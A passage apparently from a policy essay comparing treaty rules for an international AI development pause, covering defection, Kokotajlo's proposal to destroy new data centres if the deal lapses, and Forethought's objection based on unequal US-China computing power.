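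If a defector needed only two weeks to win, none of the four rules would protect the other parties against cheating, because the race would be over long before month three. The rules would differ only when a party left openly. The surrender rule would then be the best, since it removes the departing party's chips before releasing it. The combined clause would be among the worst, because it would release both large parties on the same day, with their data centres ready and each afraid that the other was two weeks from winning.

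Kokotajlo's answer to this problem is to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the aim is to return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, so that a new race would be no faster than the one they had stopped. A drafter could add this to the combined clause by requiring every party, if the pause lapsed, to destroy the chips it had installed since the pause began.

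Forethought doubts that governments would give up their new chips, because the losses would be immediate and enormous, and a new president might not share the fears that led to the deal. The losses would also be unequal. In Plan A's projection for 2040, the United States has a little under twice as much computing power as China. If both kept only the stocks they had set aside at their pre-deal levels, the American advantage would be ten to one. China would therefore have a strong reason to keep its new chips, even if the United States had broken the agreement.
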